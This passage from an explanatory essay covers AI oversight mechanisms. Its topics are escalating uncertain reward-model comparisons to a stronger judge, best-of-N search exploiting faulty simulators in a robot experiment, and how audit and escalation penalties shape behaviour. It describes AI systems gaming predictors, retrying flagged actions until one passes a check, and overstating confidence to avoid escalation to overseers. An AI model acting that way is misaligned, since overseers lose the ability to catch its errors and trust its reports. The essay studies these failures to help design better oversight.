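A system can also escalate uncertain comparisons instead of penalising them. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that estimates how far each comparison lies from its training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model.

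On RM-Bench, a set of comparisons designed to mislead reward models with differences in style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was right 88.1% of the time. Escalating the most uncertain 44% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 gave an accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for escalating the same number at random. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain comparisons than random ones.

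The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without escalation and 29.8% when 18% of comparisons went to the judge. Escalating a similar number at random gave 28.5%, and two other random settings did worse than no escalation, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The training was also short, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the AI searches harder. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to people but did not test this.

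### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the worked example. A model that controls a simulated robot arm proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulation predicts the result of each sequence, scores it for safety and progress, and selects the best. The researchers put known errors into the second simulation only, so they could compare its predictions with what happened to the arm in the first.

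Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5% when predictions were accurate, but only to 9.1% when they were faulty. Search still helped on average, but the errors removed most of the safety gain. In one group of tasks that tested safety around people, increasing the candidates from 30 to 75 raised the violation rate from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

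They also tried a filter that discards every action the faulty simulation predicts to be unsafe. On the same set of saved decisions, the number of unsafe actions that passed the filter and were chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. In the worked example, the same increase in candidates would multiply the errors by about 14. Errors probably grew less here because the candidates resembled one another and the unsafe ones did not always score highest. The filter could not have caught these actions at any setting, because the simulation predicted no violation.

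### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise uncertain actions | Extra models, and some good but unusual actions | The predictor is confident and wrong |
| Limit the search | Some of the improvement that search brings | The operator can't tell where quality peaks |
| Check the chosen action | Panel time on a large share of decisions | The check misses the error, or the AI keeps trying until something passes |
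| Recalibrate on chosen actions | New verdicts for each version of the system | The predictor or the search changes |

**Limiting the search** doesn't always worsen results. In the worked example, an AI that considers 10 actions does as well as one that considers 100, and it takes overrated actions a tenth as often. The best number of actions to consider is about 31 if an overrated action deserves a rating of 0, but about 9 if it deserves −10. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one peak or trough as the search intensifies. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting, but it needs true scores for a sample of responses. For an AI that predicts its overseer's verdicts, those scores would have to come from deliberation.

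Another limit is to choose at random among the candidates, favouring those with high scores. With 75 candidates and one kind of simulator error, this cut violations in the robot experiment from 7.8% to 5.2%. It helped less with another kind of error, and no single setting was best for every error. Yu and colleagues object that limits which keep a model close to its usual outputs discourage all unusual responses equally, including better ones.

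The panel's workload depends on whether the flag checks random actions or the ones the AI chooses. In the worked example, assuming no false alarms, the flag would pick out 0.9% of random actions, or 90 in 10,000. But about 63% of the actions the AI chooses are overrated, and the flag catches nine in ten of those, so about 57% of all decisions go to the panel. That is about 5,700 cases in 10,000, far more than the 500 that the panel in earlier examples could handle.

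In return, unflagged errors fall from 9.5% of decisions to 6.3%. This gain disappears if the AI responds to each flag by trying its next-best action until one passes, because it then ends up with the action it would have chosen if it had discarded every flagged action at the start. Claude Code's auto mode limits these retries by returning to the user after three blocks in a row.

Flag rates can also fall in use. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one threshold escalated 24% of comparisons on a benchmark but only 7% of those that came up in training. Operators therefore need to measure the flag rate and the error rate on the actions the system chooses.

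**Recalibrating on chosen actions** makes the errors much easier to find. Unflagged overrated actions make up only 0.1% of random actions, so a 95% chance of seeing one requires about 3,000 audits, as in the previous section. They make up 9.5% of chosen actions, so 30 audits give the same chance.

Reweighting old verdicts is a poor substitute. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies prediction when a model fitted to past data also proposes the new cases, as when scientists use a model to design proteins. But even correct weights need past examples of the relevant errors, and 300 random calibration cases have a 74% chance of containing no unflagged overrated action.

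Collecting new verdicts on the actions the AI chooses solves this problem only for the current system. If the operator certifies the AI when it searches 100 candidate actions and then lets it search 1,000, the error rate in the example rises from 9.5% to 63%. Retraining the predictor on its errors also changes which actions it overrates, so the panel has to audit the AI's new choices.

### Charging for escalation

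Panel time is expensive, so an operator may train the system to use less of it. Suppose the training reward subtracts 30 units for each escalation and 500 for each error that somebody discovers. On a case with a 10% chance of error, the average penalty for acting is 50 if every error is discovered, so the system learns to escalate. If only half of errors are discovered, the average penalty falls to 25, and training pushes the system to report enough confidence to avoid the flag. If errors are discovered only through audits of 1% of accepted cases, the average penalty is 0.5.

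The operator can correct for this by increasing the penalty for each error an audit finds. With a 1% audit rate, a penalty of 500/0.01 = 50,000 brings the average penalty for acting back to 50. But these large penalties will be rare, which makes training slow and noisy.

Rewarding the system for expressing uncertainty can also go wrong. *UCPO* (2026) examines training methods that compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "unsure" 0.5. On easy questions the average might be 0.9, so "unsure" is below average and the model learns to stop using it. On hard questions the average might be 0.1, so the model learns to say "unsure" too often. *UCPO* proposes adjusting the reward as performance changes.

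A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score, for example, charges (q − y)², where q is the stated probability that the overseer will approve and y is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. If the true probability is p, the expected charge is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. With a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and stating 0.95 costs 0.27. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Brier score for reward models partly because it can use graded labels. A panel that votes three to two would give a target of 0.6, where ordinary training on preferences would record only which side won.

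The rule loses this property if the same reward also includes a penalty for escalation. Suppose the system escalates below 94% confidence and its honest estimate is 93%. Reporting 94% adds 0.0001 to the Brier penalty but avoids an escalation penalty of 30, so the Brier penalty would need a weight of more than 300,000 to prevent the overstatement. A better design trains the forecaster on the scoring rule alone and accounts for the escalation penalty in a separate threshold, as Chow's rule does.

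Scoring rules also encourage honest probabilities only on the kinds of cases used in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, says that training with a proper scoring rule calibrates a judge on the target cases, but that judges built from general-purpose language models aren't automatically calibrated.

Even if the forecaster reports its actual confidence, the part of the system that proposes actions can learn to avoid escalation. If its reward includes a penalty for escalating, training favours any action that the forecaster confidently predicts the overseer will approve, including actions it overrates. If the flag rate falls, the operator should audit the chosen actions to see whether their error rate has fallen too.
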